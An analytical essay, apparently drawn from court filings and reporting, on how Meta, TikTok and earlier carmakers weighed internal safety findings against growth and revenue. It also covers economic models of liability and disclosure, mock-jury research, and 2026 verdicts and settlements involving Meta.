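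In April 2020, Meta told its well-being researchers that it would not introduce tighter default settings. According to the brief, managers also asked them for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The researchers wrote a note supporting the decision, arguing that tighter settings would stop new users from befriending people they didn't know. This is a real cost, especially for a teenager with few friends nearby. But one of the researchers had privately written that Meta should "man up and default people".

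The proposal came back that August, and the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended a launch. Only the growth team opposed it, predicting 2.2 percent fewer daily teenage users in five years, and Meta did not launch. The Washington Post had reported resistance from the growth team's leaders two years before the brief appeared (carried in Anchorage Daily News, 2023). Meta had quantified the benefit but still gave the growth forecast more weight, so this case doesn't fit the explanation that companies neglect benefits they can't measure.

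Meta lists private defaults for under-16s among its 2021 protections. These applied to new users, who saw a sign-up screen with the private option already selected. One employee complained that the change hurt teenage engagement and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", Meta's measures of abuse. Poor execution may partly explain the lack of detectable benefit. In February 2022, Meta found that half of message requests to teenagers still came from adults, partly because its block didn't cover senders whose age it couldn't predict. Meta extended private accounts to all teenagers in late 2024, about five years after the researcher's recommendation.

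The districts multiply the 5.4 million by 365 and say that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". Elsewhere they describe the same figure as unwanted interactions in general, so the estimate does not show that all of them were between adults and minors. Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed the allegations and called the company's safety work for teenagers "broadly effective", Insurance Journal reported.

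### Hidden likes and optional settings

In 2019 Adam Mosseri announced that Instagram would test hiding like counts on posts, because its researchers had linked those counts to people comparing themselves unfavourably with others. In the test, called Project Daisy, teenagers and adults compared likes less often, and researchers concluded that hiding the counts would make people "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves". But hiding the counts also cut advertising revenue by 1 percent and time spent by 0.29 percent.

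Mark Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice" about not counting likes but that he was unconvinced a full launch would be positive. Meta shelved the change until 2021, when it made hiding like counts an optional setting. Instagram said some people found hidden counts helpful and others found them annoying, so it was giving everyone a choice.

It's hard to say whether Meta should have given up the revenue. The districts quote researchers calling the benefit statistically significant, but even a tiny improvement can be statistically significant in a large enough test. The districts also don't say whether the 1 percent was of Instagram's revenue or all of Meta's. One percent of Meta's revenue would be about $1.6 billion a year at 2024 levels.

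One Meta employee described Daisy as a rare change that could improve well-being for almost everyone, and doubted that any broad well-being change could launch if this one couldn't. Another wrote that the bar for such changes was "too high to be achievable".

An optional setting is an attractive compromise for a company because it hardly affects the guardrail metrics. The reason is that hardly anyone turns it on, as the brief's figures for Meta show:

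| Optional tool | Who turned it on |
|---|---|
| Hidden like counts | 0.72% of users after launch; 3.48% of young Instagram users from January 2023 to March 2025 |
| Take a Break | 0.45% |
| Quiet Mode, which limits notifications | 0.26% of Instagram users |
| Limits on comments and messages from strangers | 0.08% of young users |

Meta's research showed that users had trouble finding these tools, and a researcher testified that people never went into the settings menu to turn them on, so low use doesn't prove that people dislike the tools.

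The team behind Take a Break, Instagram's reminder to close the app, wanted to test a version that was on by default for new teenage users. Leaders would not allow it because they saw it as a "one-way door", a feature that Meta couldn't withdraw without looking bad. The team also planned to disregard any version that caused a material loss of growth, engagement or revenue. Meta predicted that the optional version would have no effect on time spent on Instagram, and that more than 99 percent of teenagers wouldn't use it.

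Meta's fear that a launch would be hard to reverse is understandable, since newspapers would report the removal of even a useless safety feature as a step backwards. But Meta could have run a small test without committing to a launch. It refused, so it never learned whether the feature would work.

Mosseri told the Oakland jury that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". He said the low early use became "entirely moot" once Meta turned the feature on for teenagers in late 2024. Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, replied that Meta did this after the states had sued, according to Michigan Public.

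### TikTok's one-hour prompt

TikTok showed teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use a day by default, which avoided the problem of low uptake. In the company's own test, teenagers' average time on the app fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

Kentucky, one of the states suing TikTok, quoted internal company documents in its complaint but redacted them so badly that reporters could read them. According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool by three measures, starting with whether news coverage made the public trust TikTok more, Louisville Public Media (2024) reported. None of the three was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10 percent, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

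TikTok planned to revisit the design of its time-limit prompt if teenagers' average use fell by 10 percent, to about 98 minutes. Persuading the average teenager to stop at 90 minutes, half an hour past the limit, would therefore have triggered a review. That review would not necessarily have weakened the prompt. But OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes a complaint against the company as saying that TikTok did not revisit the design when the prompt reduced use by only a minute and a half. TikTok said the complaint took outdated documents out of context.

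### Filters that imitate plastic surgery

In October 2019, Meta suspended filters that imitate plastic surgery. It consulted 18 outside experts, and a large majority recommended a ban. In May 2020, Zuckerberg decided that people could make and share the filters but that Instagram would not recommend them. He has since explained under oath why he allowed them.

At the Los Angeles trial in February 2026, he said there wasn't enough evidence that the filters caused harm and that he had a "high bar" for limiting people's expression (Education Week, 2026). He said removing the filters completely would have been too "paternalistic" (Fortune, 2026) and called the compromise "quite a reasonable" one (Daily Journal).

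Staff had listed "competitiveness/growth" among the key considerations. They argued that any restriction would probably reduce engagement if people went elsewhere, but gave no measurement of the loss. If this argument influenced the decision, Meta demanded stronger evidence of harm than of lost growth. Zuckerberg had relied on a similar hunch in a 2016 email quoted by The Markup, writing that telling parents about teenagers' live videos would "probably ruin the product from the start".

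His argument about free expression is stronger for adults than for children. One senior executive, whose daughter had body dysmorphia, emailed him that the decision was wrong given the risk to minors. Banning the filters only for teenagers would have answered most of the objection about paternalism. But the ban would have missed some teenagers, because Meta had ages for only about 55 percent of people, according to an employee writing in April 2020. Meta now blocks teenagers from using the filters.

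### Seventeen strikes

The districts cite testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, that an account could commit 16 violations "for prostitution and sexual solicitation" before Meta suspended it on the 17th. An internal document used the phrase "trafficking of humans for sex" for the same category.

Reviewers and automated systems make mistakes, so companies have a good reason to allow more than one strike. But mistakes can't easily justify allowing 17. If one flag in five were wrong, and the errors were independent, an innocent account would get three wrong flags in a row less than 1 percent of the time.

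Nobody has produced a growth forecast for this rule. The same internal document called the area "severely under-resourced", so the deciding factor may have been the staff needed to review more accounts. Similarly, Jayakumar testified that when she asked for a specific way to report child sexual abuse material on Instagram, colleagues said it would be too much work to build and would bring in reports that Meta would have to review.

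Jayakumar's description of the rule doesn't mention children, and solicitation can include adults selling sex independently. Critics sometimes describe the rule too broadly. After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, for example, treats it as a decision to tolerate people reported for trafficking minors. According to Insurance Journal, Stone says Meta now removes accounts as soon as someone flags them for sex trafficking. He didn't say when the rule changed or whether the new rule also covers solicitation.

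### Fraudulent advertising at Meta

The best evidence in dollars concerns advertisements for scams. In late 2025 Reuters published several investigations based on internal Meta documents, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces them. These are the main figures and Stone's answers:

| Subject | Figure in Meta's documents | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from ads for scams and banned goods, 2024 | 10.1% of the total, about $16 billion | "Rough and overly-inclusive"; the true figure was lower |
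| Revenue from scam ads with clear signs of fraud | About $7 billion a year | No specific answer |
| Expected penalties for scam ads | Up to $1 billion | No specific answer |
| Revenue that enforcement could cost, first half of 2025 | 0.15% of the total, about $135 million | From a revenue projection, not a hard limit |

Stone said the 10.1 percent estimate included many legitimate ads but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said Meta had made the estimate to validate its planned spending on enforcement.

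The 0.15 percent cap is a guardrail metric expressed in money. It applied to the team that vets suspicious advertisers, and it counted revenue lost from blocking scams and from blocking honest ads by mistake. The manager in charge wrote "Let's be cautious" and "We have specific revenue guardrails." If staff treated the cap as a limit, it would have restrained them even if Meta considered it only a projection.

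If 10.1 percent of the half-year's $90 billion in revenue came from banned ads, that was about $9 billion, and the $135 million cap was 1.5 percent of it. The team could probably remove a larger share of the banned ads than that, because Meta sells advertising space by auction, and when it removes an ad, another advertiser usually takes the space for a little less. If the replacement paid 90 cents for every dollar lost, the team could remove about 15 percent of the banned ads before reaching the cap.

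Meta also aimed to reduce such ads' share of revenue from 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025. It could meet this target and stay within the cap only if removing the ads cost it very little.

Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. That threshold makes sense under the formula for police referrals if wrongly banning an honest business does 19 times as much harm as letting a scammer continue. Such a ratio seems hard to justify, because a business can appeal a ban but a victim may never recover the money. Meta did charge likely scammers below the threshold more for their ads, which reduces the harm of not banning them. The documents also describe more lenient treatment of big customers. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, but some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than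 500 strikes without being blocked.

One document compared expected penalties with revenue. Ads with "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which staff thought would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. As evidence of progress, he said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because Meta's handling of reports had discouraged users from filing them. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scam messages.

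Meta was able to reduce scams and other banned ads from China when it tried. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut their share of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers from about 19 percent to 9 percent. According to a document, the team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. But in May 2025, when one employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind many of the banned ads, another answered no because "the revenue impact is too high".

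Meta also considered verifying every advertiser's identity. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8 percent of revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. It could have introduced the checks in any country in under six weeks. Staff planned to announce worldwide verification in 2025, but leaders cancelled the announcement. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and that other tools were more effective.

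### Growth targets, promotions and pay

The public record documents growth targets much more clearly than pay tied to them. At the Los Angeles trial, lawyers presented goals for people to spend 40 minutes a day on Instagram in 2023 and 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg called these "internal benchmarks" for comparing the app with others, according to iPhone in Canada's *Mark Zuckerberg Testifies in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's June 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites an email in which Meta's chief financial officer asked for updates on goals that included millions of teenage users.

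Zuckerberg also testified that teenagers bring in less than 1 percent of revenue, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. That figure understates what teenagers are worth to the company, because a 14-year-old who joins Instagram may use it for decades, and her friends have more reason to use it if she is there. Meta could therefore have a financial reason to reject a safety change that might drive teenagers away.

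The districts connect only one promotion to these decisions, and it is weak evidence. Two researchers wrote a note against private defaults in April 2020, and Meta promoted one of them a month later. A promotion normally reflects many months of work, and the brief does not show that the note was the reason.

Targets can influence decisions even when no bonus depends on them. A growth team that forecasts a loss of users is doing its job, and nobody on it is accountable for the unwanted messages. Decisions can also affect who stays at the company. Meta staff built a system to identify posts likely to make people feel bad about their looks, so that Instagram could recommend fewer of them to teenagers. A former colleague testified that Mosseri did not approve the project and that the data scientist and the engineer who worked on it quit.

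### When companies accepted a cost

Companies sometimes make safety changes that lose them money or users. The clearest case is Taiwan, where regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, and the company hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline.

Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads fell by 96 percent. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29 percent in the places that required it. The difference may come from Taiwan's other measures, which included its own AI system for scanning ads. Meta's algorithms showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, which moved part of the harm abroad and let Meta recover much of the lost revenue.

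Public pressure has led Meta to make safety changes without a law requiring them. Meta began verifying political advertisers in 2018, after foreign groups bought fake political ads during the 2016 US election. Rob Leathern, who oversaw the work, expected the company to extend it to all advertisers, but it didn't. In August 2025 Reuters asked about internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, but Meta removed those passages within the month and said they were erroneous.

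Firms adopted other changes because the revenue loss was small. According to Stone, Meta's surcharge for suspected scammers reduced scam reports in tests and cut total ad revenue only slightly. Suspected scammers who kept advertising paid more, which offset some of the lost ad sales.

A senior sponsor may help too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of outside pressure. Francesco Fogu says Teen Accounts came out of his team's July 2023 meeting with Mosseri, but the states sued later that year, before the accounts launched in September 2024. The accounts' effectiveness is also disputed. According to After Babel, Arturo Béjar and outside researchers tested 47 of the safety features and found 64 percent ineffective or no longer available. Meta said they had misstated how its tools work.

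Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states revived several changes the company had once rejected. Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers and keep their accounts private by default, and to block filters that imitate surgery or extreme makeup. EPIC, a privacy group, called the terms an improvement but said many overlapped with state laws or with protections Meta already claimed to offer.

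The settlement also addresses the fear that users will go elsewhere. In its statement on the agreement, Meta (2026) says that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another, and it urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. This argument is convenient for Meta, but it's also fair, because a teenager who switches to a less protective app is no safer. If both rivals sign on, Meta will block teenagers overnight from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. instead of midnight to 6 a.m. It will also change the default daily limit from two hours on Facebook and Instagram combined to one hour on each, although a teenager who already divides her time equally between the two apps would still get two hours.

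## Whether the law punishes knowing or failing to act

When its researchers find a harm, a company considers both lost growth and the damages it may have to pay, which a written finding can increase. If an app injures a teenager in a way nobody at the company foresaw, the company may owe nothing. But if a slide from two years earlier describes the danger, the teenager's lawyers can argue that the company was negligent in leaving it in place and deceived parents by calling the app safe.

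This makes the conduct in the court files puzzling. A company that feared lawsuits could avoid the research and create no record of the danger, or it could do the research and fix what it found. A company that studies a danger and doesn't fix it seems to pay for the research and also take on the greatest legal risk.

### What plaintiffs have to prove about knowledge

How much knowledge matters depends on the legal claim. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. In a failure-to-warn claim based on negligence, plaintiffs can win by showing that the company should have known of the danger, so ignorance is not always a defence. Proving this may take years of expert argument, but one internal slide showing that the company did know can replace much of it.

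In a deception case, the plaintiffs' best evidence that a company's statements were false is often the company's own research. Punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation as punishment, usually require proof that the company knew of a risk and went ahead anyway. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, so its knowledge hardly matters.

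US law therefore mostly punishes failing to act or misleading people, but knowledge makes both easier to prove and can greatly increase what a company has to pay. A company that never looks for harms gives up the chance to fix them cheaply, but it also avoids creating the most damaging evidence.

### What economic models predict

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed when liability gives people enough reason to find out how dangerous their activities are. He found that strict liability leads to the amount of research and care that is best for society, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. A company that pays for all the harm it causes will want any research that prevents more harm than the research costs.

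Shavell found that under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court considers only how careful the company was or also whether it should have investigated. He and Louis Kaplow showed that negligence can even lead people to do too much research. Someone who learns how much care the law requires, and takes that much, is not liable for the accidents that still happen, so the knowledge can be worth more to that person than to society.

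Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to learn whether its product is dangerous. A company that doesn't know can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may discover that it needs expensive precautions and more expensive cover. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may therefore prefer not to know, even if the research is free. This probably matters more for a start-up than for Meta, which can absorb large losses without insurance.

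A legal duty to publish findings can also discourage research. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, imagine many firms, each selling a different product whose risk it doesn't know but can pay to learn. Customers know the average risk across all products, but they can't tell whether a silent firm did any research.

Suppose there are 100 such firms, half of them test, and each product's expected harm is equally likely to be 2 or 10, which averages 6. If publication is voluntary, the 25 firms with good results publish them, while the 25 with bad results and the 50 that never tested stay silent. The silent firms' products have an average expected harm of about 7.3, so customers who reason correctly will assume 7.3 for each. A firm that knows its product's expected harm is 10 gains by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish it from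 the firms that never tested.

If the law requires publication, that firm has to disclose the 10. Customers will also assume 6 instead of 7.3 for a firm that doesn't test, since they know it isn't hiding anything. Both effects discourage firms from testing. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for the public, because a duty to publish reveals every existing finding but reduces the number of new ones. The choice makes no difference in their model under strict liability, since customers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk.

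Firms in the model can't use their research to make products safer, so the findings matter only because they affect prices and purchases. This fits Instagram poorly, since it charges its users nothing and few 14-year-olds will infer anything from a company's silence. But the model still shows a weakness in any rule that requires companies to publish research without requiring them to conduct it. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much research firms did, compulsory publication would clearly be better.

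### Three cases in which a company decides whether to look

This example adds a decision that Polinsky and Shavell leave out, whether to fix the flaw. Suppose a product has a 0.3 chance of containing a flaw that would cause harm of 100. Testing costs 2 and always reveals the flaw, and fixing it costs 40. Testing the product and fixing any flaw it reveals is best for society, because this costs 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14 on average, while doing nothing causes average harm of 0.3 × 100 = 30.

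The company's choice depends on how much it expects to pay for a flaw, which is the damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them.

In Case A, the company expects to pay 150 for a flaw it knew about and 10 for one it didn't. It chooses not to test, because that costs it 0.3 × 10 = 3, while testing and fixing would cost 14 and testing and then shelving the result would cost 2 + 0.3 × 150 = 47.

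In Case B, courts are tougher on companies that should have known, and the expected payment for an unknown flaw rises to 50. It now costs the company 15 not to test, so it tests and fixes any flaw it finds. It does so only if the expected payment is above about 47, which is less than half of the harm.

In Case C, the company expects to pay 10 whether it knew or not. If it tests and finds a flaw, it will shelve the result, because a fix costs 40 and saves only 10. Testing and shelving costs 5, compared with 3 for not testing, so the company will test only if the research is worth more than 2 for other reasons.

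| Case | Expected payment for a known flaw | Expected payment for an unknown flaw | Don't test | Test and fix | Test and shelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 10 | **3** | 14 | 47 |
| B | 150 | 50 | 15 | **14** | 47 |
| C | 10 | 10 | **3** | 14 | 5, minus the other value of the research |

Case C describes the pattern in the court files, in which companies paid for research but left some of the dangers in place. Research also helps technology companies improve products, recruit scientists and answer regulators.

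Case C is consistent with juries punishing knowledge severely. If a company thinks there is only a one-in-15 chance that someone will sue, get the documents and win, it can expect to pay only 10 for a known flaw, even if the damages would be 150. A social media company that Section 230 had protected for years could naturally have assumed such low odds before Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021. If the company was wrong about the odds, its decision will later look irrational to anyone reading the documents in court.

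Meta's internal comparison of scam-ad revenue with likely penalties is the closest real example of this calculation. Taiwan then threatened fines that changed the result of that comparison, without anyone having to prove what Meta knew about a particular ad.

Punishing knowledge can also backfire. Suppose a company in Case C values its research at 5, so it tests and shelves the findings. If courts punish known flaws heavily and do nothing about unknown ones, the company moves to Case A. Testing and fixing then costs it 14 − 5 = 9, while not testing still costs 3, so it stops the research and the flaw stays. If courts also punish the company for what it should have known, as in Case B, not testing costs 15 and the company fixes the flaw. A company that valued its research at more than 11 would test and fix even in Case A.

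Once a company knows about a flaw, it can't save money by not testing, and a threatened payment of 150 is a strong reason to spend 40 on a fix. Heavy penalties for knowledge can therefore speed up action on old findings while discouraging new tests.

The example leaves out a lot. Real findings are uncertain, fixes often work only partly, and companies can lose customers or staff over a scandal even if no court makes them pay. Some executives also want to avoid hurting people. Most importantly, the example has a single decision-maker who bears all the consequences. In a real company, the research team benefits from a study, the growth team loses users if someone acts on it, and the legal department handles the lawsuit years later. The company can therefore fail to act on a finding even when fixing the problem would save it money, because nobody with authority over the product ever adds up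 the costs and savings across teams.

### What the Ford Pinto memorandum was about

Car makers faced this problem long before social media companies did. In the popular version, Ford knew that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind, calculated that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair, and left the tank unchanged. Even MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, repeats the claim that Ford rejected the $11 change because of this calculation.

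Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that Ford's memorandum dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and that Ford prepared it in anticipation of a federal safety regulation. In it, Ford estimated that a design change would cost $137.5 million and bring $49.6 million in benefits. At $11 a vehicle, that cost would cover 12.5 million vehicles, several times the number of Pintos Ford ever built. The memorandum was therefore not a decision about the Pinto's fuel tank.

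Ford's numbers were still poor. It valued each burn death at $200,000, a figure Viscusi traces to typical court awards to the families of people killed in accidents. Those awards mainly replace lost income, whereas the relevant measure for deciding how safe to make a car is what people would pay to avoid a risk of burning to death. If Ford had tripled its values for deaths and injuries, the benefits would have exceeded the costs.

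Correcting the story doesn't clear Ford. The lawsuit that made the memorandum famous, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, arose from a rear-end collision in 1972 that killed the driver of a Pinto and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. When a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, it relied on Ford's crash tests, which had shown what happened to the fuel tank in a rear-end collision. Those tests resemble a shelved internal safety finding more closely than the memorandum does.

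General Motors (GM) had a document that fits the popular story better. In 1973 an engineer, Edward Ivey, calculated that preventing all deaths from fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car, again valuing each death at $200,000. Plaintiffs in a later case said that GM could have moved the tank to a safer position for $8.59 per car. Viscusi recalculates the benefit using $7 million per death, a typical estimate at the time of the trial, and gets $77 per car. Ivey had added that a human life was "really beyond value, subjectively", but in 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages after seeing his analysis. One juror told reporters that people were "just like numbers" to the company.

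### Mock jurors who punished the calculation

Viscusi, an economist, thinks juries in such cases punish companies for doing the analysis at all. In *Corporate risk analysis*, he argues that liability should depend on whether the company chose a reasonable level of safety, not on whether it weighed the costs. To test how jurors respond, he gave 489 people eligible for jury service a written case about a car with a dangerous electrical system.

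The company could have spent $40 million, or $400 per car, on a design that would have prevented ten expected deaths, but it kept the old design. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the problem in new cars. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. A second study, with 206 people, tested two more versions.

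| What the company did before keeping the old design | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, the safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
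| Did an analysis and explained that similar ones had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that placed the highest value on life faced the largest award. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated that value as an amount they had to exceed to send a message. They also seemed to care little about how expensive the safer design was. When the company had done no analysis and the safer design cost $1 million per life saved instead of $4 million, 92 percent of jurors favoured punitive damages and the median award was still $1 million.

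Viscusi also blames hindsight. Jurors know that someone died, so they compare that person's life with the few dollars a safer part would have cost. MacCoun replies that the experiment can't show this, because everyone in it knew about the deaths and only the company's reasoning varied. He suggests that jurors may reject weighing lives against money. If he is right, their verdicts reflect a moral disagreement with economists, and clearer jury instructions wouldn't remove it.

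Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises the research programme to which Viscusi contributed. Exxon paid for much of that research while appealing a $5.3 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Vidmar objects that the mock trials were very short and one-sided. In one of them, participants read 13 sentences about the case, only two of which gave the company's position. Real juries hear a full defence, and they seldom award punitive damages over products. Vidmar and a colleague counted about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida's state courts from 1989 to 1998, and only about 7 percent of these were in product cases.

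These criticisms make the dollar figures unreliable as predictions. The comparison between groups is stronger because all of them read a similarly short case. It suggests that a written calculation can increase an award. But a company may not protect itself by avoiding analysis, since the first row of the table shows that 85 percent of participants wanted to punish a company that had done none. In that version, the company "thought there might be some risk" but didn't believe it was significant, so participants may have been punishing it for failing to find out.

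Viscusi's experiments also tested documents that put a price on lives, whereas most of the research in the Meta litigation consists of surveys and experiments that describe harm without pricing it. Jurors might react less angrily to a survey, or more angrily if the company ignored it without even working out what a fix would cost.

### Whether lawsuits will end internal research

Viscusi warns that companies may respond to large verdicts by giving up risk analysis. His main example is GM's faulty ignition switch, which could turn off a moving car and which GM has linked to 124 deaths. He found no sign that GM had ever compared the cost of a recall with the lives it would save, and he thinks the company had learned from earlier verdicts not to. An investigation that GM commissioned in 2014 found that the company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in writing.

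That is decent evidence that fear of lawsuits changed how people at GM wrote. It is weaker evidence that verdicts ended the analysis, because Viscusi infers this from the absence of documents he looked for, which careless management could also explain. Silence didn't protect GM, since the US road safety regulator fined it $35 million for failing to report the defect.

The legal reply to Viscusi's warning is that ignorance can itself be negligent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a case about asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and has a duty to test it. A court that enforces this duty moves companies from Case A towards Case B. But the duty is difficult to enforce, because plaintiffs have to show what a study the company never did would have found. They can use outside research, users'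 complaints or a competitor's findings, but the defence can dispute each of these.

Ignorance is probably a worse defence for chatbot companies, because a family can often recover the conversation that preceded a death, as Adam Raine's parents did. The family can then ask why a company that stored its users' conversations never checked how its chatbot responded to suicidal users. A company that didn't measure the problem would miss a warning, and the plaintiffs would still have their main evidence.

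Recent evidence on whether companies are cutting research is mixed. The best evidence that lawsuits discourage it is that Meta talked to lawyers about redesigning the MYST study and refused staff proposals to study teenagers' health. But Instagram restricted access to its sensitive research after the 2021 leak, before most of the lawsuits, so fear of bad publicity may matter as much as fear of damages.

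However, Meta says it has approved hundreds of youth studies since 2022, a period in which it faced more litigation than ever. Without earlier figures, this doesn't show that its research increased. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI published its estimates of how many users were suicidal or psychotic. More measurement can therefore follow a lawsuit, at least when the public already knows about the harm and the company wants to show that it is responding.

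The most likely effect is that companies keep doing research but choose safer questions. This would be hard to detect from outside, because the number of studies could stay the same or rise.

Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies that analyse risks properly. If a company follows the government's method, uses the government's value for a life and finds that a safety feature costs more than it is worth, plaintiffs could not use the analysis against it. If the analysis favours the feature and the company still leaves it out, the company would lose that protection. In the example above, a company would get no protection if it rejected a fix that cost 40 and would prevent harm of 100.

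The proposal suits cars better than social media. The US Department of Transportation publishes a dollar value for preventing a death, about $9 million when Viscusi wrote, and engineers can estimate how many deaths a stronger part would prevent. No comparable official value exists for a month of a teenager's anxiety or an unwanted sexual message, so a company could get the answer it wanted by choosing a low value.

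## What juries, judges and settlements have made of internal documents

In 2026, juries and judges began deciding what companies must pay when their own documents show they knew of a danger. Most of the results could still change, because Meta has appealed or plans to. The settlements contain no finding that anyone broke the law.

| Case | Type of outcome | Amount | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
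| New Mexico, child safety (March) | Jury verdict: deceptive and unconscionable practices | $375 million | Meta says it will appeal |
| Los Angeles, one young woman (March) | Jury verdict: negligence and failure to warn | $6 million | The trial judge let it stand; Meta has appealed |
| Kentucky school district | Settlement by four companies, no finding | $27 million | Nothing to appeal |
| New Mexico, public nuisance (August) | Judge's ruling after a trial without a jury | $567 million | Meta says it will appeal |
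| 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories (August) | Settlement by Meta, no finding | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years | A federal judge has approved it for the states in her case |
| New Mexico, privacy (September and October) | Jury verdict; a judge then set the penalty | $25 billion | Meta expects to win on appeal |

### What each claim requires

A plaintiff claiming negligent design or failure to warn must also show that the company's carelessness helped cause her injury. Even when internal research proves what the company knew, it can't show what made a particular teenager ill.

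A state suing for consumer deception avoids much of that difficulty because its case is about what the company said. It has to prove that the company made a false or misleading statement or left out an important risk. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so a document showing that executives knew the truth can greatly increase what the company has to pay.

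Public nuisance is an old legal claim for harm to a whole community, such as smoke from a junkyard. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the state's common law requires an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. The state's nuisance statute also requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly" and without lawful authority.

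### How the suits get around Section 230

In New Mexico's courts, Section 230 makes a company immune only if it runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and somebody else provided that information. Meta clearly runs such a service and its users write the posts, so the lawyers fought over whether the claim treated Meta as a publisher or speaker.

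In a briefing for legislators, the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state's complaint deliberately targeted Meta's conduct in "designing and maintaining its products" rather than suing it as a publisher. Judge Bryan Biedscheid accepted the distinction, relying partly on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The alleged danger came from the filter and the app's reward system, which encouraged reckless driving, and not from anything another user had posted.

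He also cited *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge". The appeals court held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't cover. This reasoning helps plaintiffs overcome a Section 230 defence but strengthens a First Amendment defence, since the First Amendment may protect a company's own expression.

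Design became harder to separate from content when Biedscheid had to decide what Meta should change. He refused to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, although he said they contribute to problematic use. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his reasoning that such an order could do unreasonable damage to Meta's ability to compete, and might conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230 because these features directly affect how content appears. He said that regulating them was a job for the legislature or the executive. A company can therefore lose a case about its design and still keep some of the features at issue.

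### The evidence in New Mexico

New Mexico used evidence from its own investigation as well as Meta's files. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that state investigators created accounts posing as children, then recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. The jury also saw internal correspondence, heard from executives, engineers and former employees, including Arturo Béjar, and considered public statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri and Antigone Davis. Meta's lawyers replied that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful material, though some gets through.

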